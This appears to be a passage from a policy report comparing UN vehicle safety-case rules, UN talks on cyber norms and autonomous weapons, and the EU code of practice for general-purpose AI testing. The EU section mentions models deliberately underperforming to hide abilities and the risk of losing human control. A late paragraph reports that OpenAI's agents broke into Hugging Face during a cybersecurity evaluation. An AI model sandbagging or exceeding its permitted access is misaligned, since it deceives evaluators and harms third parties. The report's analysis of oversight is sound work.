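The safety case therefore let governments agree without settling how safe a vehicle must be. That is an achievement, since the fuel and biological weapons studies stalled on similar questions. Governments have agreed on what evidence a manufacturer must provide and how to organise it. But the safety case is only partly an evaluation standard, because two competent assessors could read the same one and disagree about whether the vehicle is safe enough.

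### Two treaties for two legal systems

The EU and Japan require government approval before a manufacturer can sell a type of vehicle, so the 1958 treaty suits them. An authority in one country checks the vehicle against a UN Regulation, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval without repeating the work. This makes the regulation valuable to manufacturers, but a country may have to rely on a foreign authority's judgement of a safety case, and a manufacturer might look for the most lenient authority.

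In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval. Britain replied that the paragraph applied only to the authority granting the approval.

The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of what will be Regulation No. 185 to the members of the 1958 treaty on 30 July. Under the treaty, the draft becomes law unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months. A country can also refuse to apply it without blocking the others. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote, which was too optimistic.

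The United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government checks afterwards, takes part through the 1998 treaty, as do China and Canada. The treaty produces a common text for each country to adapt. The members established the new regulation, now No. 26, by a consensus vote of the EU and eleven countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, explains that each member should then start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A member that decides it can't do so has to tell WP.29 why.

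Having two treaties let the experts agree on the technical content without first deciding which legal system was better. Canada's representative credited this to a principle of neutrality, under which both texts would contain the same technical requirements. Governments negotiating over AI could use the same approach, because some would want to approve models before release and others would rather rely on developers' own declarations.

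The weaker treaty, however, guarantees very little. At the end of July 2026 the American regulator opened a year-long comment period on new guidance for automated driving. The guidance may cover safety cases and safety management systems, so the UN work may well influence it, but compliance will be voluntary. In January China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that meets the UN requirements may therefore have to meet further ones in China.

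### What was still open at the vote

The drafts that GRVA approved in January 2026 still had text in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. The experts had until June to remove the brackets. Many of the last changes were editorial, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) also lists changes to data recording and to what a vehicle does when it can't continue driving normally. In May, a month before the vote, GRVA noticed that the joint group had accidentally left out some text it had already agreed, and added it.

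At the same session, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the delegates postponed the question until after the vote.

Amending existing regulations was a bigger job, because many assumed a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 92 proposed amendments to 88 regulations. France had warned in November 2025 that some amendments might miss the June date, but the forum adopted about 90 along with the new rules. Questions about crash protection and lamps that mark automated vehicles remained open.

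The joint group's new mandate provides for at least two more rounds of amendments, and its first session under that mandate runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague. GlobalAutoRegs lists some of the proposals. Britain wants clearer terms for remote support, which can range from sending guidance when a vehicle's software can't handle a situation to driving the vehicle from an office. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want stricter rules for handing control back to a human. For example, a vehicle showing the driver a film would have to stop it when the handover begins.

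The European Commission is studying measurements that might eventually make the safety requirement more precise. Researchers tested possible warning signs on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front performed best, with a score of 0.883, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is useful for monitoring, but recognising a crash in recorded data does not show that one automated system is safer than another.

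### Too vague and too prescriptive

The most detailed criticism came from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, though it supported adoption. It complained that the draft did not say how to measure a competent and careful driver, or how many scenarios were enough, so manufacturers might face an "infinite test space". It also objected to the rule that a system's driving must not cause collisions, because sensors can fail and vehicles can't stop instantly. In the example of the child and the van, it isn't obvious whether a vehicle travelling at the speed limit caused the collision.

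The Alliance also found the draft too prescriptive. The rules on simulation even covered the qualifications of individual staff, and the safety case had to follow a set structure even if a company had already organised its evidence differently. These complaints are consistent with each other, because the UN text fixes much of the method but leaves the required result fairly open, whereas the American tradition is to fix the result and leave the method to the manufacturer.

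Carmakers have an interest in lighter rules, so their remarks about cost deserve some caution. Their point about measurement is harder to dismiss because the regulator had made it too. The Alliance also claimed that no country has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth the draft requires. Authorities in Japan and Germany do have some experience, having approved systems for limited motorway driving by 2022. But keeping a car in its lane on a motorway is a much narrower task than driving a taxi through a city, so the claim may be right for the harder cases.

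*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) makes the more practical criticism that GRVA's method calls for manufacturers to test against scenarios but doesn't supply the tools. Someone has to build a database of scenarios from crash records and ordinary driving, and two companies with different databases could test quite different things. In September 2026 GRVA set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios. The forum also has a guidance document to help authorities apply the rules consistently, but the document can't add new obligations.

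### Applying the method to general-purpose AI

The largest difference is that driving is a bounded task. A manufacturer can restrict its vehicle to certain roads, speeds and weather, and then argue that it has covered the foreseeable situations. A general-purpose model has no comparable limits, since it may write software, give medical advice and control other programs. A safety case for everything it might do would be impractically long or very vague.

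Developers could still write safety cases for narrower claims, such as the claim that a model does not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. This claim specifies a user and a harm, so a tester knows roughly what to look for. The tester would also have to assume that some users will try to defeat the safeguards, whereas most road users do not try to make vehicles crash. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI also relies on developers' own documentation, but it applies within one jurisdiction.

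Monitoring AI models would also be harder than monitoring vehicles. A crash leaves a damaged vehicle at a known place and time, with a recorder inside. A developer may never find out that someone used its model to plan an attack, and if anyone can download the model, the developer may have no records of its use.

The vehicle experts also started with institutions that AI lacks. The 1958 treaty had been in use for six decades when they began, and many members had authorities that could refuse to approve a vehicle. An AI commission could copy the method's text fairly quickly, but it would still need governments to name assessors, pay them and give them power to act on a poor safety case.

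*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the Global Technical Regulation took roughly ten years. Any fixed set of AI test questions would have become useless several times over in that period. But a rule about how to argue for safety can outlast the tests used as evidence, so the time needed to agree on one is less of an obstacle than it seems.

The vehicle experts have not worked out how to assess the AI itself. Some newer vehicles use "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. In October 2026 Japan told the joint group that such systems make it hard to see why a vehicle made a decision, to reproduce its behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues and then consider whether the rules need changing.

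WP.29 has a separate group on AI in vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Revisions on Terms of Reference of IWG on AI* (2026) describes how several governments concluded in March that the group's one-year plan had been too ambitious, and the forum revised the group's mandate. Sweden supported the change but said the forum would eventually have to clarify how approval authorities should assess the use of AI.

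## The UN expert groups on cyber security and autonomous weapons

The UN groups on cyber security and autonomous weapons had no industry pushing them towards agreement the way carmakers pushed the vehicle experts, and several of the governments preferred to keep their freedom of action. The groups argued mainly about law and conduct, so they are more useful as evidence about deadlines and consensus than about measurement.

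### Experts who speak for governments

The UN usually studies a disputed security question through a group of governmental experts. States name the members, the mandate lasts a year or more, and the group reports only if everyone agrees. VEREX, the biological weapons group, worked this way. Some groups have 15 to 25 members and meet in private, while others are "open-ended", meaning any party to the relevant treaty can take part.

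Governmental experts, many of them diplomats or lawyers, usually follow their governments' instructions, whereas members of a scientific panel give their own judgement. Vignard (2018), in *Manifestos and open letters*, observed that every delegation in the autonomous weapons talks had expertise in arms control but only a few included specialists in AI or robotics. The chairman invited many scientists to speak in 2017. Few other scientists attended, although the meetings were open to observers.

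The advantage of the format is that governments have already accepted an agreed report by the time it appears. But their agreement shows what they will tolerate, which may have little to do with the evidence.

### Six groups on cyber security

The UN General Assembly has used the format six times for cyber security, with mixed results.

| Years | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 15 | No report |
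| 2009–2010 | 15 | A short report recommending further talks |
| 2012–2013 | 15 | Agreement that international law applies to states' conduct online |
| 2014–2015 | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | 25 | No report |
| 2019–2021 | 25 | Guidance on the norms, and agreement that the laws of war apply to cyber operations in armed conflict |

Under the 2015 norms, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. That December the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report. The whole UN membership had endorsed the work of twenty experts within months, but the norms stayed voluntary and nobody was assigned to check compliance.

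The next group could not agree on how international law applies to cyberspace. Its draft covered self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war. Cuba's expert objected that such language would turn cyberspace into a battlefield and legitimise military action there. The American expert replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to want no limits on what they did online. Russia and China reportedly also objected. All these governments had accepted that international law applies, and no technical finding could have settled their disagreement over how.

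In 2018 the United States and Russia sponsored rival resolutions, so the General Assembly set up both a sixth expert group and a working group open to all UN members. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021, and open working groups then replaced the expert groups. IISD reports that the second working group finished its four-year mandate by establishing a permanent Global Mechanism on cyber security.

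Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes the path to that agreement, in July 2025, as narrow. Governments agreed on the permanent forum partly by saying less about its purpose. Russia, Iran and their allies wanted a new binding treaty, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), and successive drafts dropped their references to the laws of war. The chair also removed wording on international law that everyone had accepted in earlier years.

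### Autonomous weapons since 2014

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the first informal meetings of experts and the 2016 decision to create a formal group. The parties have renewed the group's mandate ever since.

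| Period | Form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Informal yearly meetings | Decision to create a formal group |
| 2017–2019 | Formal group | Eleven guiding principles |
| 2020–2021 | Formal group | No agreement on new rules |
| 2022–2023 | Formal group, renewed yearly | Reports largely based on existing law |
| 2024–2026 | First three-year mandate | Agreed "elements of an instrument" |
| 2027–2028 | Two-year mandate | An instrument is due, with its legal force undecided |

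Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the parties referred the subject back to the experts in December 2021, after Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules. Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

The mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which, as SIPRI explains, left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* gives the deadline as the end of 2026, but "preferably before the end of 2025". The group missed the earlier date. It held only thirty days of formal meetings over the three years.

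The chairman of the autonomous weapons group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks. The final version describes the weapons, restricts those that cannot comply with the laws of war, requires human judgement and control, and covers responsibility for harm and ways to reduce risks. Many delegations wanted two tiers, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest.

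The United Nations transcript of the last day shows that the description depends on what a weapon "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. The group rejected proposals to base it on a weapon's purpose or main function. To determine whether a particular drone was covered, a government would therefore need to find out what it could do without an operator, most obviously by testing it.

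That evening, with the report unfinished, in den Bosch suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock". Diplomats use this fiction to work past a deadline without officially missing it. The stopped clock probably explains why the chairman dates the adoption to Friday 4 September 2026, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended early on the 5th.

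### One clause on testing

The December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains a very short provision on testing. States "should" ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, partly through "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". Other clauses recommend legal reviews, repeated after significant modifications, and measures against biased data and against operators' tendency to trust machines too readily.

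Almost everything that an evaluation standard has to settle is missing. The draft has no test conditions, number of trials, acceptable error rate or method of scoring, and no outsider would see the results. Suppose a country tests a drone's ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and it makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is then below:

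$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A system that makes no errors in 30 trials could still have an error rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 error-free trials, the limit falls to 0.1%. Two governments could run these two tests and both follow the draft. Even the larger test would reveal little about how the system would perform on the battlefield if the simulated vehicles looked unlike the real ones.

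The delegates still argued over the brief wording. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final session, records Australia and Mexico asking for references to "realistic" simulations. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", since other methods might also show how a weapon would perform. The Red Cross had suggested the term "representativeness", which is closer to the tester's concern that a test should resemble actual use. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, was wary of relying even on realistic simulations. One reason for caution is that a simulation includes only the situations its designers thought of.

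States had a similar dispute over whether weapons should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The United Arab Emirates had asked what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. Australia, France and Singapore proposed adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", which made the words easier to accept but did not answer the question. Britain pointed out that several of the words were technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. Engineers could have proposed definitions and measurements, but this was not part of the mandate, and thirty days of meetings among legal and military negotiators were unlikely to produce them.

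On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch kept disputed terminology in the paragraph and added an explanation. He also changed a requirement that people understand the weapon to a requirement that it "can be understood", because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. The references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed over the next two days. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, which also lost its references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons.

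The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes a US military directive that requires rigorous verification and realistic tests in relevant environments. If the Americans objected to the language on testing, it was hardly because they oppose testing. A government can require such tests at home and still refuse an international text that others might use to judge its weapons. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require a country to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Biological inspectors faced the same concern about secrets.

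The most concrete test material came from workshops outside the negotiations. The UN's disarmament research institute ran them on four mornings that week, and UNODA lists them as side events. Delegates worked through realistic situations in which armed forces might use autonomous weapons and discussed the legal questions they raised. The workshops were designed for legal analysis, but a technical group could turn such scenarios into tests, much as the vehicle experts did with traffic situations.

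### The decision of 21 November

The report went to a conference that the convention's parties hold every five years. By then 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked for a one-year negotiating mandate.

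At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. It wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion.

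The United States also opposed binding rules. In 2021 it argued that a non-binding text would clarify existing law and encourage responsible behaviour. China's position is less clear. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China supports a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", meaning after agreement on definitions and scope. The September report contained an agreed description of the weapons, but China still asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate".

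The Red Cross wanted negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027. ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the others to target only objects that are military by nature. It considered even the draft report enough to start negotiations on.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to continue talks for two more years. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the verb as "elaborate". According to A News, the expert group will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, so a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a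 "significant achievement". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

Both judgements are fair. After a decade of discussing the weapons, governments have agreed to draft a text, which is progress. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the new deadline does not commit governments to having one by 2028.

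### How an extension weakens a deadline

A deadline puts pressure on negotiators only if they dislike what happens when it passes. The choice in November can be simplified to three outcomes, which each kind of government ranks differently.

| Outcome | Government seeking a treaty | Government opposed to a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Start treaty negotiations | Best | Worst |
| Extend the talks | Second | Best |
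| End the talks | Worst | Second |

Without agreement, the mandate expires. Opponents of a treaty would rather let it expire than start negotiating one, so they block negotiations. Supporters and opponents both prefer an extension to ending the talks, so they agree to extend the mandate. Everyone can foresee this result, which gives opponents little reason to make concessions earlier. They can also keep developing the weapons while the talks continue. Supporters have reason to accept an extension, since refusing would end the forum and still leave them without a treaty.

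The deadline for the September report had more force because the parties were waiting for a text. In den Bosch could tell delegates on the Thursday that they had a day and a half left. They met the deadline largely by cutting text. He had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons because some governments would not accept "shall" and a weaker verb might have diluted existing law. Agreeing how to measure reliability could take months of technical work, so a late deadline under a consensus rule favours deleting disputed sentences, which takes minutes, even when nobody is trying to delay.

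The campaigners' one-year mandate would have committed governments to negotiating a treaty, which is an important difference, but governments could have extended that mandate too under the same consensus rule. A mandate needs to specify what happens if the experts do not agree. For example, it could require them to publish the competing proposals or send the text to a body that can vote. Extensions can also be useful when they allow time for a defined piece of work, as they did for the seismic experts' trials.

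The ranking changes if ending the talks would lead to a treaty elsewhere. Campaigners raised this possibility in 2021, citing the landmine ban that willing states had negotiated outside the convention in 1997. The General Assembly can decide by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold its own meeting on autonomous weapons. In autumn 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Russia has said that discussion in other forums would be "counterproductive", which suggests that it takes the alternative seriously.

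### Keeping the military powers in the room

The best argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the countries that build the weapons in the negotiations. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would restrain its members and perhaps make the weapons less respectable, but it would not cover many of the most advanced systems. China favours the expert group because the major powers belong to it.

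Consensus also produced a common description of the weapons and a requirement for human judgement and control. According to a Lieber Institute commentary, the report does little more than repeat existing law, but the UN deserves credit for gaining time to understand the technology. That time is useful if governments use it, but so far they have spent most of it on wording. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a treaty.

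Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) argues against the rule, accusing India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using it to block treaty negotiations. The accusation is about right for the decisions on whether to negotiate, but it explains less about why the testing clause is vague, because even the clause's supporters offered no measurements.

An AI commission would face the same choice over membership. A testing standard that the United States and China rejected would miss most of the leading models, so the commission would have a strong reason to keep both involved. But neither would need a veto over every technical finding. The seismic expert group included rival governments and required consensus only on the main text and common procedures.

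## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

Thirteen experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They consulted companies, researchers and campaigners but settled the wording themselves, without the consensus rule that let any government block the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. They then submitted the code to a regulator, which accepted it. Much of the code covers how developers should test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

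Drafting the code was close to the work of an expert commission, but within a single jurisdiction. The EU's member states had already agreed on a law and a regulator, so the experts didn't have to satisfy governments that distrusted one another.

### A deadline in the law

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because of "systemic risks", the large-scale harm such models might cause. They must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes the Act. Hardly any such protocols existed. The Act called for a code of practice to supply the details by 2 May 2025.

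The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office looked for expertise, experience, independence (including no financial interests), and a mix of genders and countries. Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the international report on AI risks, led the working group on technical safeguards. Three other groups dealt with transparency and copyright, risk assessment, and company governance.

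An opening consultation drew 427 submissions by September 2024. The working groups started in October and planned to meet three times each, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), while the companies that would have to follow the code had separate workshops. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November, gave participants two weeks to comment, and received 354 responses. A second draft followed on 19 December and drew 336 responses. The chairs published a third in March 2025.

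The experts missed their deadline by ten weeks, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. According to GPAI Oversight, a compliance website, the official decisions that the code was adequate came on 1 August. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply the next day, as planned, so the delay left companies with less time to prepare.

The AI Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. A company that disliked the code therefore risked official rules over which it might have less say, whereas governments opposed to a treaty in the autonomous weapons talks had little to fear from a missed deadline.

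### Testing under the safety chapter

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to always assess four risks: that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, that it enables large cyberattacks, that it manipulates people on a large scale, and that humans lose control of it. They must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

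The rule on elicitation addresses the problem ARC-AGI-3 exposed. Companies must use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid missing an ability, including one that a model hides by deliberately underperforming. Their testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers the company is worried about, and must give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have in real products. If a company sells a model with features that preserve its reasoning between steps, a cyber test run with those features off would probably break this rule. So for safety tests, the European experts preferred something like the ARC Prize Foundation's adapter over its standard harness.

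The chapter puts numbers on some of the practical arrangements:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Time for testers | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations |
| Access for testers | Where appropriate, the model's reasoning, internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Evidence | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
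| Reporting | A report to the AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Updates | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Outside research after release | The company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases |

The samples let the AI Office check how a company ran and scored its test, much as the seismologists could remeasure a waveform. But five is very few. Suppose a software bug spoils 2% of the model's answers. The chance that at least one of $n$ random samples reveals it is:

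$$P = 1 - 0.98^n$$

The chance is about 10% for five samples and 87% for a hundred. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would first need a reason to.

Companies also choose the test questions and the scoring method. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' published practices with the code. It includes results on "pass@5", which counts a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts would score $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, on this measure if the attempts were independent. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore report 20% and 67%, and both could comply as long as they explained their scoring. The code makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't make them comparable, so it is only part of an evaluation standard.

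Companies also set their own thresholds. For each of the four risks, a company defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before going ahead. The company makes the first judgment about its own model, and the AI Office receives its reasoning.

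### How the rule on outside testing changed

Under the first draft, companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office, before releasing a model. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* highlighted this as new. The drafters had not yet decided when outside testing was appropriate or who was qualified to do it, so they asked the participants.

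Participants disagreed about whether the code should require outside testing. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies considered the field of outside testers too immature for strict requirements and feared that a testing rule would become a requirement for approval before release. Other participants wanted compulsory testing. The drafters narrowed the requirement and made clear that companies could disagree with the testers' conclusions. Industry submissions on the third draft still asked for outside assessment to be optional.

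| Version | When outsiders must test before release |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Always, to a "sufficient" extent |
| December 2024 | If the company can't show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise to test it |
| July 2025 | Unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the company can't find a qualified tester |

The final rule is weaker than the first draft but in some ways stricter than the second. A company that calls its model "similarly safe" has to show that it scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. New flagship models usually do score higher, so the exemption should mostly cover smaller ones. A company that can't find a tester must have searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then account for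 the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The drafters dropped lack of in-house expertise as a separate reason for outside testing and no longer named the AI Office as a possible tester.

The second draft set numerical targets for evaluations. A company would aim to spend 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation for the most serious risks as on its largest project unrelated to safety. Half of the evaluations for the highest risk level would have to be reproduced, and companies would have to state the uncertainty of every evaluation used as evidence. The drafters removed all of these targets in March 2025 and said that they had sharpened the reporting requirements instead.

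Hours are a poor measure of elicitation, since a weak team can also put in many hours. But an inspector can count them, while experts may disagree about what is "state of the art". Dropping the target on uncertainty is harder to defend. Companies must now report how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, but the list of what to report doesn't include margins of error. The code mentions statistical significance only as one way of showing that a test is valid.

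### Why companies signed a voluntary code

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must still meet their duties under the AI Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) explains that a company that doesn't rely on the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Following the experts' text is easier for most companies than devising and defending their own method, even if they dislike parts of the text.

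European product law normally creates this incentive through harmonised standards, which official standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A product that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes how heavily the AI Act relies on these standards. The code gives companies a little less protection, because following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The drafters described the code as a bridge until standards for general-purpose models exist.

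Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it had to show in other ways that it met the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

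The incentive works because companies want to sell in the EU and a regulator there can punish them. An international commission would have neither a market nor a regulator of its own. Governments could still give its text similar force if each recognised it in national law as an optional way to comply.

The code has also begun to influence practice outside the formal process. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model policy for developers, mainly on the code's safety chapter and to a lesser extent on a Californian law.

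### Talks before fines

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks. It can also ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office has so far preferred talks to formal enforcement. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool, with formal powers for cases where they don't suffice. The office had held such talks since 2025, and most of the relevant companies were following the code by then. No fine or forced withdrawal under these rules appears to have followed by early December 2026. Talks can correct a faulty test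 faster than a legal case, but they are not public, so outsiders can't tell how strict the office has been.

The office has also started to fill gaps in the code. In July 2026 it presented 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring outside testers on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports positive feedback and some concerns, and describes the proposal as the office's current view. A scoring system would make it harder for a company to pick a friendly tester or to claim that no qualified tester exists.

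The drafters had asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, and the AI Office now has one. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, which first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission did not yet have its formal powers, but it could have commented.

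### The standards that held up the law

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have taken far longer on a related task. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), companies can use these standards to show that they meet the Act's requirements for such systems.

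The Commission originally asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). In January 2026, several were not expected until April 2027. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission began to draft interim guidance in case the standards were delayed further.

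Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the committee's delays to its size and diversity, the need for consensus, and a request for standards on subjects with no established practice. He also points out that Europe's rules on medical devices suffered similar delays. All three explanations are plausible, but the code's drafters also faced a new subject and hundreds of participants. They could, however, hear an objection and overrule it, which a consensus committee can't easily do.

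The exceptional measures moved the standards bodies somewhat closer to the code's method. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for handling comments. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the fast track could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The committee had already faced complaints about openness, and the European Ombudsman took up a case that raised questions about the committee's transparency and mix of experts.

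In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules until the standards and other guidance were ready, with two final dates in case these were late. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the eventual agreement made those dates fixed. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) gives the slow progress of standards and guidance as the main reason for the delay.

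| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates were probably the better choice. If the law had applied only once the standards were ready, anyone could have delayed the law by delaying the standards.

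The comparison makes the code look somewhat better than it should. A harmonised standard has to be precise enough for companies in many industries to apply and for others to check, while the code lets a handful of very large companies choose the tests, scoring and thresholds. The code's drafters finished almost on time partly because they left out much of the detail that slows a standards committee down.

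### Complaints from several sides

Meta's complaint that the code goes further than the law has some basis when it comes to outside testing. The AI Act's preamble mentions testing by a company's own staff or by independent outsiders, as appropriate, while the code normally requires both. The drafters replied in the second draft that their narrower rule matched their reading of that passage. A company that disagrees can comply with the Act in another way, but it then gives up the certainty that makes the code attractive.

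Civil society groups thought the experts had left out too much. The first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. By March 2025 discrimination had moved to an optional list. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital rights group CDT objected that the Act gives bias and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk, and blamed a narrow interpretation of the Act. The final code ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, although much weaker models can discriminate too. Companies now have to consider discrimination and privacy when they look for further risks, but they need to evaluate them only if they conclude that the risk is systemic.

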